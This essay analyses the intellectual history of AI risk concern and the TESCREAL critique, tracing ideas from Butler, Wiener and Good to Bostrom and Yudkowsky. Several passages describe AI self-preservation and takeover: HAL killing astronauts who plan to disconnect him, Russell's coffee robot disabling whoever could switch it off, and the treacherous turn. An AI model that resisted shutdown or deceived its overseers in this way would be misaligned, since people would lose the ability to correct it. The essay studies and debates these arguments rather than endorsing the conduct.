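Longtermism has three premises:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people who are alive now.
2. There may be vastly more of them than there are of us.
3. Some things that people can do now would predictably make those lives better, or decide whether anyone lives them.

Anyone who accepts all three has reason to make the far future a priority. Strong longtermism makes it the overriding priority, which also requires believing that effects on the far future are large and predictable enough to outweigh whatever else the same money could do. Greaves and MacAskill wrote, in a line that Globaia reproduces, that one may simply ignore an action's effects in the first hundred or even thousand years.

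The case for preventing extinction needs a further assumption. If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later do not suffer, since they never exist. Counting their absence as a loss requires thinking that it is good to create happy people, and not only to make existing people happy. Torres left over this assumption. They told Menhard that the view treats people as containers for holding value, whereas happiness matters because it is good for the people who have it.

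The premises of longtermism are much older than the word. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian must care about posterity as much as about contemporaries. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, worked out how much a nation should save for its descendants. He refused to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible". Ramsey's mathematics has nothing to do with heredity, although the paper has a link to eugenics through John Maynard Keynes, a committed eugenicist who edited the journal that published it.

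Derek Parfit added the case of extinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion more. The astronomer Carl Sagan had reasoned in the same way in a 1983 article on the climatic effects of nuclear war. He calculated that 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity lasted ten million years, about as long as a successful species does. Both men were writing about nuclear war, and neither was a transhumanist.

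### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) extended the estimate of possible lives beyond the Earth. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, could support 10<sup>23</sup> human beings at a time or, if computers ran their minds, 10<sup>38</sup> lives in every century. Each century of delay in settling it would therefore mean the loss of 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives. Bostrom did not conclude that humanity should develop the technology as fast as it can, though his estimate might seem to support that.

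Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million" because the galaxies will last for several billion years. He reduced the utilitarian's duty to one maxim, which was to minimise existential risk.

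Longtermists acknowledge that they took this from Bostrom, a transhumanist, so it is a case of descent. They also took the posthuman content, since most of the people in the larger population estimates are digital.

Torres credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety, but in the Truthdig conversation they applied the term to people who had worked on existential risk before it was coined. If working on existential risk makes someone a longtermist, the claim is true almost by definition and does little to show that longtermism produced the worry about AI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were also writing about the danger from AI before "Astronomical Waste" appeared.

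### Does AI risk concern need future people?

If the chance that AI will kill everyone is 5 per cent, the median estimate at the Oxford conference in 2008, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive is 400 million. That is around five times as many people as died in the Second World War, and it does not include people who have not yet been born.

The sum shows only that the danger would be large. Whether work on it is worthwhile also depends on how much of the danger the work would remove. GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for about $5,000, so $10 billion spent on them would save two million people, or 0.025 per cent of the world's population. To do as well without counting future people, $10 billion of work on AI would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, for instance from 5 per cent to 4.975. People who think that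 safety research is mostly useless will doubt that it could achieve even this. Governments in rich countries, however, routinely pay far more than $5,000 to prevent one death. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who both worked at Oxford institutes close to effective altruism, argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks than governments now do.

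The probability matters just as much. At 5 in a million, the expected toll falls to 40,000, and the case for making AI a priority would then depend on counting people not yet born. Brennan says that hardly anyone reasons this way, because people who worry about AI generally expect it within decades and think the danger is considerable. Brennan therefore regards the quarrel between Torres and the longtermists as a disagreement about facts. This seems right about most people in the field, though Gebru's acquaintance at the conference did argue from a minute probability. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) also support Brennan's view. He gave AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change one in a thousand, so a longtermist who shared Torres's view of AI would have other priorities.

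Leaving out future people changes what one should do about AI. Bostrom noted in "Astronomical Waste" that if only existing people count, and technology might greatly lengthen their lives, then delay is very harmful, since around 60 million of them die every year. Someone who counts only the living can still be alarmed about AI, but has less reason to want a very long pause.

People who count only the living also have less reason to accept terrible means. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered, in a passage that Truthdig reprints, that there should be enough survivors to repopulate the Earth, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Suppose a policy would lower the chance of extinction by five percentage points but might set off a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. If only the living count, the policy is worth at most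 a ten-point increase in the chance of that war. If future people also count, and survivors would rebuild, almost any increase is acceptable. Torres's fear of what longtermists might justify is therefore reasonable, but it is an objection to one way of weighing the danger, and people who have never accepted that way can still worry about AI.

### Two cosmisms

Ben Goertzel's cosmism, the C in the acronym, has much less in common with the Russian kind than the name suggests.

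Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, believed that humanity's common task was to use science to bring its dead ancestors back to life. According to The Conversation, the programme also called for people to become immortal, make human nature divine and take control of the cosmos. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who read in Fedorov's library as a young man, became a pioneer of rocketry and wanted humanity to settle space. He also advocated choosing parents to breed out imperfect people. Cosmism therefore has eugenics in its ancestry, but Gebru and Torres's line starts from British and American eugenicists, and Tsiolkovsky's ideas were his own.

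The Bolsheviks suppressed cosmism as unscientific in the 1920s, according to *State Ideology, Science, and Pseudoscience in Russia* (Terbish 2022), and it survived underground until perestroika. Sources date the name differently. e-flux's *Editorial—Russian Cosmism* dates the label "Russian cosmism" to the last years of the Soviet Union, while the publisher's description of *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel 2010) says that Tsiolkovsky and others introduced "Cosmism" around 1900. Both could be right if "Russian" was added to an older term. e-flux's *No Man's Space* says cosmism was obscure until the end of the 2000s, when Western transhumanists, including Goertzel, became interested. Meanwhile, part of the Russian elite was embracing cosmism as an answer to Western transhumanism, which makes it odd to group the two together.

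In January 2009 Goertzel posted a list of "Ten Cosmist Convictions" on his blog, noting that it was mostly by Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association. Torres quotes sentences from this list, about merging with technology, uploading minds and scientific "future magic", to show what Goertzel hopes for. Modern cosmism therefore took its name from Russia and much of its creed from the organised transhumanism that Bostrom had helped to found. Brennan calls it a near-synonym of Extropianism, which is roughly accurate for the ideas.

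### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund the start of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. For a while he held the title of Director of Research at the institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed. When he wrote about a new AGI project in 2010, so many of the institute's admirers denounced him that he published a reply. One of them had compared building AGI without certainty that it was safe to committing the Holocaust. His reply, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), disputes the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

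He complained that nobody had set the argument out clearly, so he assembled it himself from four claims. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. Third, once an AGI is clever enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it. Fourth, if a machine whose friendliness nobody has proved improves itself this way, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

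Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible. He thought the second was wrong, since human values have kept changing throughout history and have survived. He thought runaway improvement was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress towards that level to be gradual. He had no firm view on the last claim and thought nobody could have one before studying some early AGIs. In the full text, he also argues that it is probably impossible to prove the safety of any machine that could run on real computers. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom co-founded, republished the full text.

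Goertzel's alternative was to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behave, and then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. The plan's weakness is that it relies on early systems to show how later ones will behave. Bostrom's treacherous turn, published four years later, is a reason to doubt that they would. Goertzel was more afraid of "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction, and he thought that holding back would lead to the deaths of people whom AGI could cure.

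He agreed with Bostrom that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he called AGI ethics a very important problem. But he rejected the claims that this outcome was highly probable and that researchers should stop building until they had a proof. He also named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as people who knew the institute's argument and did not accept it in this strong form.

Goertzel's career is strong evidence for the claim that these ideologies drive the race to AGI. He co-edited the book that popularized the term "AGI", founded the AGI conference series, and wanted to build AGI for openly transhumanist reasons. He also has a link to a leading company, since Shane Legg worked for his firm Webmind before co-founding DeepMind. The cosmist label adds little, because Goertzel was working on AGI years before he wrote his manifesto, and Legg did not necessarily adopt his cosmist hopes.

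Goertzel's position is evidence against the claim that AI risk concern descends from the bundle. None of the four premises came from cosmism, and Goertzel, cosmism's chief advocate, thought the strong form of the argument harmful and was glad that few people believed it. The quarrel did not come from a disagreement about transhumanism either. When Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated AGI in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser began with their shared beliefs that involuntary death is bad and the right technology can prevent it, that people can improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity is on a risky course.

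## Sources of AI risk concern outside the seven movements

Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule the earth, twenty years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Over the next century, other people developed parts of the AI risk argument, most of them with no interest in breeding better humans. If the premises are older than the seven movements, the movements may have spread AI risk concern without originating it. Gebru and Torres could then be right about every link they draw and still omit many of the concern's sources.

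### Butler and Turing

Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Like Galton, he had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out, but he drew from it the idea that one dominant kind of creature gives way to another. He argued that people were building their own successors, and that machines evolved through their usefulness to people much as animals evolve through natural selection, only faster.

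Butler expected machines to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because machines would need somebody to feed them, mend them and build new ones. He noticed that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. Much of the letter is a joke, but it contains the claims that machines will surpass people and that people may lose control for good. It doesn't suggest that anyone might give a machine the wrong goal.

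Alan Turing knew Butler's idea. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes two talks that Turing prepared for BBC radio in 1951. In one, Turing said that if a machine could think, it might do so more intelligently than we do, and that even if we could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. In the other, he said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip our powers, and that we should expect them to take control as they do in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that Butler developed from his letter.

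People who worry about AI often quote those lines as a warning. Gonçalves reads them as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who feared losing their standing. He thinks Turing believed such machines were possible and rather looked forward to them, because machines that learned from their own experience might help spread power more widely. Turing is therefore a good early source for the first premise, that people may build machines far more capable than themselves, but a doubtful source for alarm about it.

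Turing had a thin connection to organised eugenics. Charles Galton Darwin, who ran the National Physical Laboratory when Turing worked there after the war, became president of the Eugenics Society in 1953, and Julian Huxley succeeded him. But Darwin dismissed Turing's 1948 report on intelligent machinery as a schoolboy's essay, so he is an unlikely source of its ideas.

### Wiener on purposes

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, came much closer to the modern argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article based on a lecture he had given the previous December. He began with a machine that could beat its programmer at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play and practice. Wiener thought this disproved the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, and he complained that people who held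 that belief had laughed off Butler.

Wiener's main worry was that fast machines would carry out instructions literally, as magic does in two stories he cited. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom goes on carrying water until the boy nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener argued that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". His military example was a computer that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive.

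More than forty years before Bostrom's paperclips, Wiener gave the more everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. As in Bostrom's story, the goal leaves out nearly everything people care about. But Wiener's factory can do only limited damage, because its planning doesn't extend beyond its own operations.

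Wiener thought people might fail to stop a machine because it could finish acting before they understood what it was doing. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because his limbs no longer report their position. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that a machine would have reason to prevent people from stopping it. Wiener touched on this only when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

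There is no obvious sign that Yudkowsky or Bostrom took the problem of goals from Wiener. He seems to have anticipated them without influencing them, as Patrick Matthew anticipated Darwin on natural selection. All three may well have drawn on old stories, since Yudkowsky also wrote about genies that grant wishes too literally. Wiener, who was outside the movements, had published the premise that matters most to the question of descent in a leading scientific journal by 1960, but the movements seem to have rediscovered it.

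### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's idea had a much more continuous history. Good, a statistician, had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war and talked with him about thinking machines. In 1959 he wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow, leading either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

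Torres describes hope for utopia and fear of extinction as a single habit of thought shared by the TESCREAL movements. I. J. Good put both into one sentence decades before the Extropians existed. A person could therefore arrive at the pairing by thinking about what a self-improving machine would do, though Torres may still be right about the movements.

The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined such a machine as one that surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. The paper is nearly sixty pages long and mostly about how the brain stores and recalls meaning, with about four pages on the machine's value. Good was in favour of building the machine, and opened the paper with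 "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Good later changed his mind. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. A few years later, Yudkowsky also went from wanting to build such machines quickly to fearing them, but Good had reached that view without having been an Extropian.

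The movements were open about their debt to Good. Vinge had credited him, and Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a paper on how quickly a machine might improve itself, begins with Good's definition and the argument that follows from it. The quotation stops just before Good's proviso about docility, which seems harmless in a paper about growth rates. By Skinner's test, the path of influence is documented and the idea of an intelligence explosion travelled along it, but the idea reached the Extropians and the other movements from Good, a codebreaker and statistician.

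### Where each premise first appears

Among those outside the movements, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom thanked in 2002, brought the subject closest to its present form. *The End of the World* (1996) discusses nuclear war, disease, pollution, nanotechnology and the replacement of people by computers, and how we should respond to such dangers. Leslie thought humanity had perhaps a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries. He was also known for defending the doomsday argument, which treats our being alive now, rather than among some enormous later population, as evidence that no such population will exist.

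Leslie's influences were already mixed. He had read *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully expects machines to succeed humans, and Goertzel counted Moravec among the well-known people behind Extropianism. But Leslie did not share Moravec's cheerfulness, and his reasons for caring about extinction came from moral philosophy. Bostrom, who wrote his doctoral thesis partly on the doomsday argument, learned from Leslie, so here too an idea moved from outside the movements to someone within them.

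Fiction also belongs in the record. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave the world the word "robot", artificial workers kill every human except one man. In Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a machine resists for the reason given in the third premise. HAL, the ship's computer, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect him because he thinks they would endanger the mission. I. J. Good advised on the film.

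| Premise | Earliest statement found | Tie to eugenics or transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| People may build machines far more capable than themselves | Butler, 1863, by analogy with evolution; Turing, 1951, about computers | Butler: none known. Turing: a former director who later led the Eugenics Society |
| The machines' goals may not be the ones people want | Good, 1959; Wiener, 1960, with the reasoning | Good: none known. Wiener: a friendship with J. B. S. Haldane |
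| A capable machine may resist correction in order to reach its goals | Wiener, 1960, in part; the film *2001*, 1968, with the motive | Clarke: later transhumanists drew on his work |
| The result may be irreversible | Butler, 1863, for loss of control; Čapek, 1920, and Good, 1959, for extinction | None known |

"None known" is a weak finding, since educated people of Wiener's generation could hardly avoid knowing a eugenicist, and an unnoticed letter or membership may turn up for any of these men. The table can support the narrower point that none of them needed a view about heredity to make his claims.

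The third premise has the weakest ancestry outside the bundle. It took shape as a general argument, rather than a fictional plot, between 2001 and 2014 in the work of Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom. Omohundro was a computer scientist with a conventional academic career, but he presented his best-known paper on the subject in 2008 at the first conference in the AGI series that Goertzel founded. This premise is therefore the best place to look for evidence that the movements supplied part of the argument as well as an audience for it.

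### Russell

Many people who joined the debate later were already established scientists, and Gebru and Torres's critics sometimes cite them as evidence that concern about AI risk arose independently. That independence is hard to show for anyone who wrote after 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, the Future of Life Institute began the same year, and by January 2015 the institute had persuaded many leading AI researchers to sign an open letter on keeping AI beneficial.

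Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has the earliest claim to be a source of concern outside the seven movements. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, and they were not very worried. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell writes that he changed his mind around 2013. While on sabbatical in Paris, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Metro when he decided that the quality of human experience was what mattered, and this led him to reconsider how his field defined success. His textbook had taught a generation of students to build machines that achieve whatever objective someone gives them. He now thought that if the objective was wrong, a more capable machine would produce a worse result.

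Russell credits Wiener with seeing this in 1960, and also quotes Turing's radio talk and *Erewhon*. But writers choose which predecessors to cite, so these may not be where he got his ideas. The third edition of the textbook, published at the end of 2009, already discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and Omohundro's argument about the drives a machine would develop. Russell's centre at Berkeley later opened with a grant of about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Holden Karnofsky ran. So his version of the second premise could easily have come from his own subject, whose mathematics assumes an objective from the start, while the third probably reached him from the Extropian circle.

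### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In interviews with *The New York Times* and *MIT Technology Review*, he attributed his concern mostly to technical observations rather than to anything he had read. For decades he had supposed that artificial neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. Then he noticed that large language models hold far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better. Thousands of copies of a model can also learn from different material and share the results at once, which people cannot do. He had thought machines more intelligent than humans were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

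Hinton knew the argument for AI risk by 2015. That year he spoke to Raffi Khatchadourian, who was profiling Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, at a Royal Society meeting that Bostrom also attended. Hinton said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Gebru suspects that Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, influenced him. She may be right, but Hinton already accepted in 2015 that a more intelligent AI would be hard to control, and by 2023 he had revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

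Yoshua Bengio had even more exposure. His institute in Montreal received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017 for research on the risks of advanced AI. Two years later he took part in a public argument on Facebook between Russell and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If success is worth 1 and someone may switch the robot off on the way with probability *p*, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it can first disable that person without penalty, its expected value is 1, so any chance of interruption gives it a reason to do so, even without an instinct for survival. LeCun answered that only an incompetent designer would build a machine without a way to add terms to its objective when it misbehaved. Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, but did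 not become a campaigner at that time.

Yoshua Bengio wrote in essays he posted in 2023 that his view of AI risk changed after several months of using ChatGPT. His estimate of when machines would match people fell from decades, or much longer, to between five and twenty years, and he thought about what that meant for his children and grandson. Gebru attributes the change to a conversation with Max Tegmark, whose institute published the letter Bengio signed that March calling for a pause in training the largest models. The two explanations are compatible, since Tegmark may have offered Bengio the letter when he had already become willing to sign it.

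Hinton and Bengio therefore look mixed in the same way. Both had met the full argument years earlier, through people close to the movements, without acting on it. Evidence of how capable the machines were becoming later moved them, and they know at least as much about that as anyone in the bundle. But when Hinton explains why a capable machine would be dangerous, he says that it may seek power as a step towards any other goal, which is Omohundro's and Bostrom's point. Their judgement on the first premise is largely their own, but on the third they are probably repeating something they learned. How much their agreement should count depends on how much weight to give agreement between people with shared sources in general.

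### Other strands in the history of AI

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, mainly objects that the genealogy is incomplete. He told Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that the TESCREAL account was very polemical and "ignores many other strands in the history of AI" when they don't suit its story. He added that few scholars had engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres used social media to attack anyone who disagreed. Lazar has also challenged the doomers. In 2023 he and two computer scientists published an essay questioning whether preventing extinction from AI was really an urgent priority.

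Torres replied that the term is relatively new and increasingly used, and that whether an account is polemical is in the eye of the beholder. Torres also said there is good reason to be upset, given how dangerous, powerful and often racist the movement is. In the remarks that Religion News Service printed, Torres answered the complaints about tone and reception but unfortunately not the one about missing strands, which was the most substantial of the three. Torres may have answered it in remarks the reporter had no room for.

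Lazar's subject was the history of AI, which is broader than the history of concern about it, and current historians support him. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a 2023 issue of *BJHS Themes*, rejects origin stories. It places AI in the history of management, which it traces back to the sixteenth century, and in the histories of colonial rule and the Cold War, when the American defence establishment paid for much of the research. It calls its method a genealogy, in the sense that Michel Foucault took over from Nietzsche. Gebru and Torres's line of descent from Galton looks very direct by comparison.

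Yet these historians do find eugenics in AI's past. They cite work by Wendy Chun and Alex Barnett on the assumption that like belongs with like, which was central to eugenics and now helps software sort people and predict their behavior. Luke Stark's contribution to the issue connects machine learning with phrenology and physiognomy, the pseudosciences of reading character from skulls and faces. The connection through statistics is easier to document. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed correlation, and in 1936 the *Annals of Eugenics* published R. A. Fisher's method for sorting cases into classes, which is still a standard topic in machine-learning courses.

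This ancestry is better documented than the one through Huxley, and it doesn't pass through transhumanism. The face-recognition systems that Gebru has criticised and nearly all of modern statistics share it at least as much as AGI does, so it can't explain why some people fear extinction and others don't.

Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Gebru, presents the genealogy as one of several ways to see AI as an ideology in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Others come from Ali Alkhatib, who thinks "AI" names a project for shifting authority from individuals to centralised power, and Dan McQuillan, who sees affinities between AI and fascism. Bender calls intelligence an ill-defined concept that rests on race science. She also notes that John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s partly to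 distance themselves from Wiener and cybernetics. McCarthy later said he had wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or having to argue with him. That may be one reason Wiener's warning had so little effect on the new field.

### Isolated warnings and an organised field

A defender of Gebru and Torres can accept every early statement in the table and still argue that little came of them. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program Wiener had used as his example, published a refutation in *Science* within months, saying that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. Nobody founded an institute or trained students in the problem, and Good's paper was a curiosity for most of the next forty years. The main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. The panellists were mostly sceptical about an intelligence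 explosion, though they favoured research on making complex systems behave predictably.

The Singularity Institute had by then existed for eight years. People from the movements wrote the books, raised the money, paid the salaries and organised the open letters, while also talking to the companies. Religion News Service reports that Sam Altman has said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres told the same reporter that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in 2025. On this defence, ideas are common, and the question is why this one became a profession.

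That defence seems right about organisations, and it makes the early warnings less damaging to Gebru and Torres than they first appear. A historian of climate policy would not stop at the first scientist to calculate that carbon dioxide warms the air. But the defence changes the subject of the genealogy from the worry about AI to the profession. Butler, Wiener and Good, the earliest known sources of the worry, then become irrelevant, but so does the claim that the worry inherits its character from eugenics, since the profession took its first premise from Good and could have taken its second from Wiener.

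We can only guess how much would have happened without the movements. Hinton's reasons for alarm in 2023 were about neural networks, and he might well have given the same interviews if the Extropian mailing list had never existed. But he would have had a harder time explaining why a more intelligent machine should seek power, and there would have been no institute ready to circulate a letter.

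## Whether the seven movements form one bundle

Members of the seven movements built most of the institutions that turned AI risk concern into a profession. Saying that "the bundle" built them is a stronger claim, because it treats the seven movements as one thing. Gebru and Torres call the movements interconnected and overlapping, but whether that makes them one bundle depends largely on what kind of connection they mean.

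"Bundle" could mean one doctrine, so that a person who accepts one of the seven movements has reason to accept the others. It could mean one social network, in which the same people found the organisations, hold the posts and give the money. Or it could mean one set of background assumptions that members seldom state and may not notice. If the movements shared a doctrine, a critic could infer what people believe from the group they belong to. A shared network doesn't justify that inference, but it shows who could have passed an idea to whom. Shared assumptions would help explain why certain questions seem urgent to members and strange to everybody else.

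### One doctrine

Some writing on the bundle treats it as one doctrine with local variations. Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man* calls transhumanism the backbone "from which all the other ideologies emerged" and says readers need not understand each ideology to grasp their shared vision. Effective altruism is an obvious exception to this lineage, since it began with Peter Singer's argument about famine.

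Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist who moves in the Bay Area's effective altruist circles, thinks Torres's characteristic mistake is to treat anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. According to Brennan, Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of the conversations they take part in, and the result is a "monolithic ideology" that few people profess.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made a harsher criticism in June 2023, three days before Torres's explanation of the acronym appeared in Truthdig. Their essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, calls the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the transhumanist think tank that published the essay, and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. In 2025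 the two argued for a futurism of the left on Bungacast's podcast *Are we living in fast times*, which still opened with the question "What is wrong with the acronym TESCREAL?"

They are right that some of the tenets clash. Extropians distrusted governments, but Hughes is a democratic socialist. Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed, while Max More thought people were too cautious about new technology. The movements also differ on whose future matters. Torres told Sirius that transhumanists at first cared about a posthuman civilisation partly because they hoped to live in it, perhaps after being frozen, and that the moral emphasis moved to the enormous number of future people only during the 2000s. An Extropian who wants to live forever and an effective altruist who gives a tenth of their income to strangers could both be right, but accepting one view gives no reason to accept the other.

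"Conspiracy theory" is a less fair description. A conspiracy involves people planning together in secret, and most of Gebru and Torres's evidence consists of published essays, public conferences and declared donations. Torres comes closest to alleging concealment in the same interview, saying that longtermists avoid mentioning their real goals in public because they know how odd those goals sound. But people can do this without a plot, as political parties do when they keep quiet about their least popular goals.

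Hughes and Sennesh's point about clashing tenets holds without the accusation, and so does a related one from *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by an effective altruist. The blogger argues that anyone can discredit a target by inventing a set that contains it together with some bad things. The blogger doesn't know what roughly half of the seven movements are, and neither do most of the effective altruists they know. This is a good reason to doubt that effective altruists hold a TESCREAL doctrine, but it doesn't show that the set is arbitrary, since people can belong to a closely connected circle without knowing its history. Showing that the set is arbitrary would require evidence that the seven movements are no more closely tied to each other than to movements that Gebru and Torres left out.

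When pressed, Torres has largely given up the doctrinal reading. Sirius objected that many transhumanists he knew were liberals or leftists, and Torres answered, "I recognize and affirm that." Torres said the term should capture the techno-utopian vision that came out of some of these movements and "gesture at the worst aspects of that", which they think have become the most influential. They think Hughes had some influence, but little compared with Bostrom. In a 2024 FAQ, Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. They would not count effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare and don't care about AGI or longtermism.

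That is a reasonable clarification, and it answers much of Brennan's complaint, but it makes the category less useful as evidence. If effective altruists are classed as TESCREALists for their interest in AGI or longtermism, it is unsurprising that TESCREALists are interested in AGI. And if the term picks out the worst aspects of several movements, it can't show that the movements are bad as a whole.

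### One network

Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017 and still runs it, jokes in *The deep lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*, an episode of the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, that he is apparently in league with cosmists to steer the development of AI, though he has never met one in some ten years in the field. Modern Cosmism was indeed never much more than Goertzel and a few friends, and by 2010 Goertzel had fallen out with the Singularity Institute over the danger of AGI.

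Habryka also concedes that the acronym "is trying to solve a real problem", because a very large connected community exists and has no convenient name. His own name for it is a long string that includes Rationalists, effective altruists, longtermists and people who work on AI safety and existential risk. That covers the last three of the seven movements but none of the first four. He won't use Gebru and Torres's term because he thinks people made it to ridicule the group, and he compares accepting it to accepting "baby killers" as a name.

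Habryka's work is good evidence of a network in this later part of the bundle. In 2021 he invited about 80 people to a retreat called the Sanity and Survival Summit, choosing those he thought embodied the virtues of Yudkowsky's Sequences and might be important to humanity's future. At the end he asked whether they would join a permanent campus. He recalls that 75 to 80 per cent said they would seriously consider changing their lives substantially, including where they lived. He later opened Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. He had picked the guests himself, at the end of a lonely pandemic, so the percentage is weak evidence about Rationalists in general. But their willingness to consider moving suggests that they shared more than opinions.

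The seven movements as a whole are more loosely joined. Seven movements make 21 possible pairs. A strict test would count a pair as joined only if one person founded an organisation, held senior office or wrote a defining text in both movements. At least six pairs pass:

| Pair | Person | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism and Extropianism | Max More | Wrote a founding essay of modern transhumanism; co-founded the Extropy Institute |
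| Transhumanism and cosmism | Giulio Prisco | Executive director of the World Transhumanist Association; drafted most of the "Ten Cosmist Convictions" |
| Transhumanism and longtermism | Nick Bostrom | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association; wrote "Astronomical Waste" |
| Cosmism and singularitarianism | Ben Goertzel | Wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*; Director of Research at the Singularity Institute |
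| Singularitarianism and Rationalism | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | William MacAskill | Co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; defended strong longtermism |

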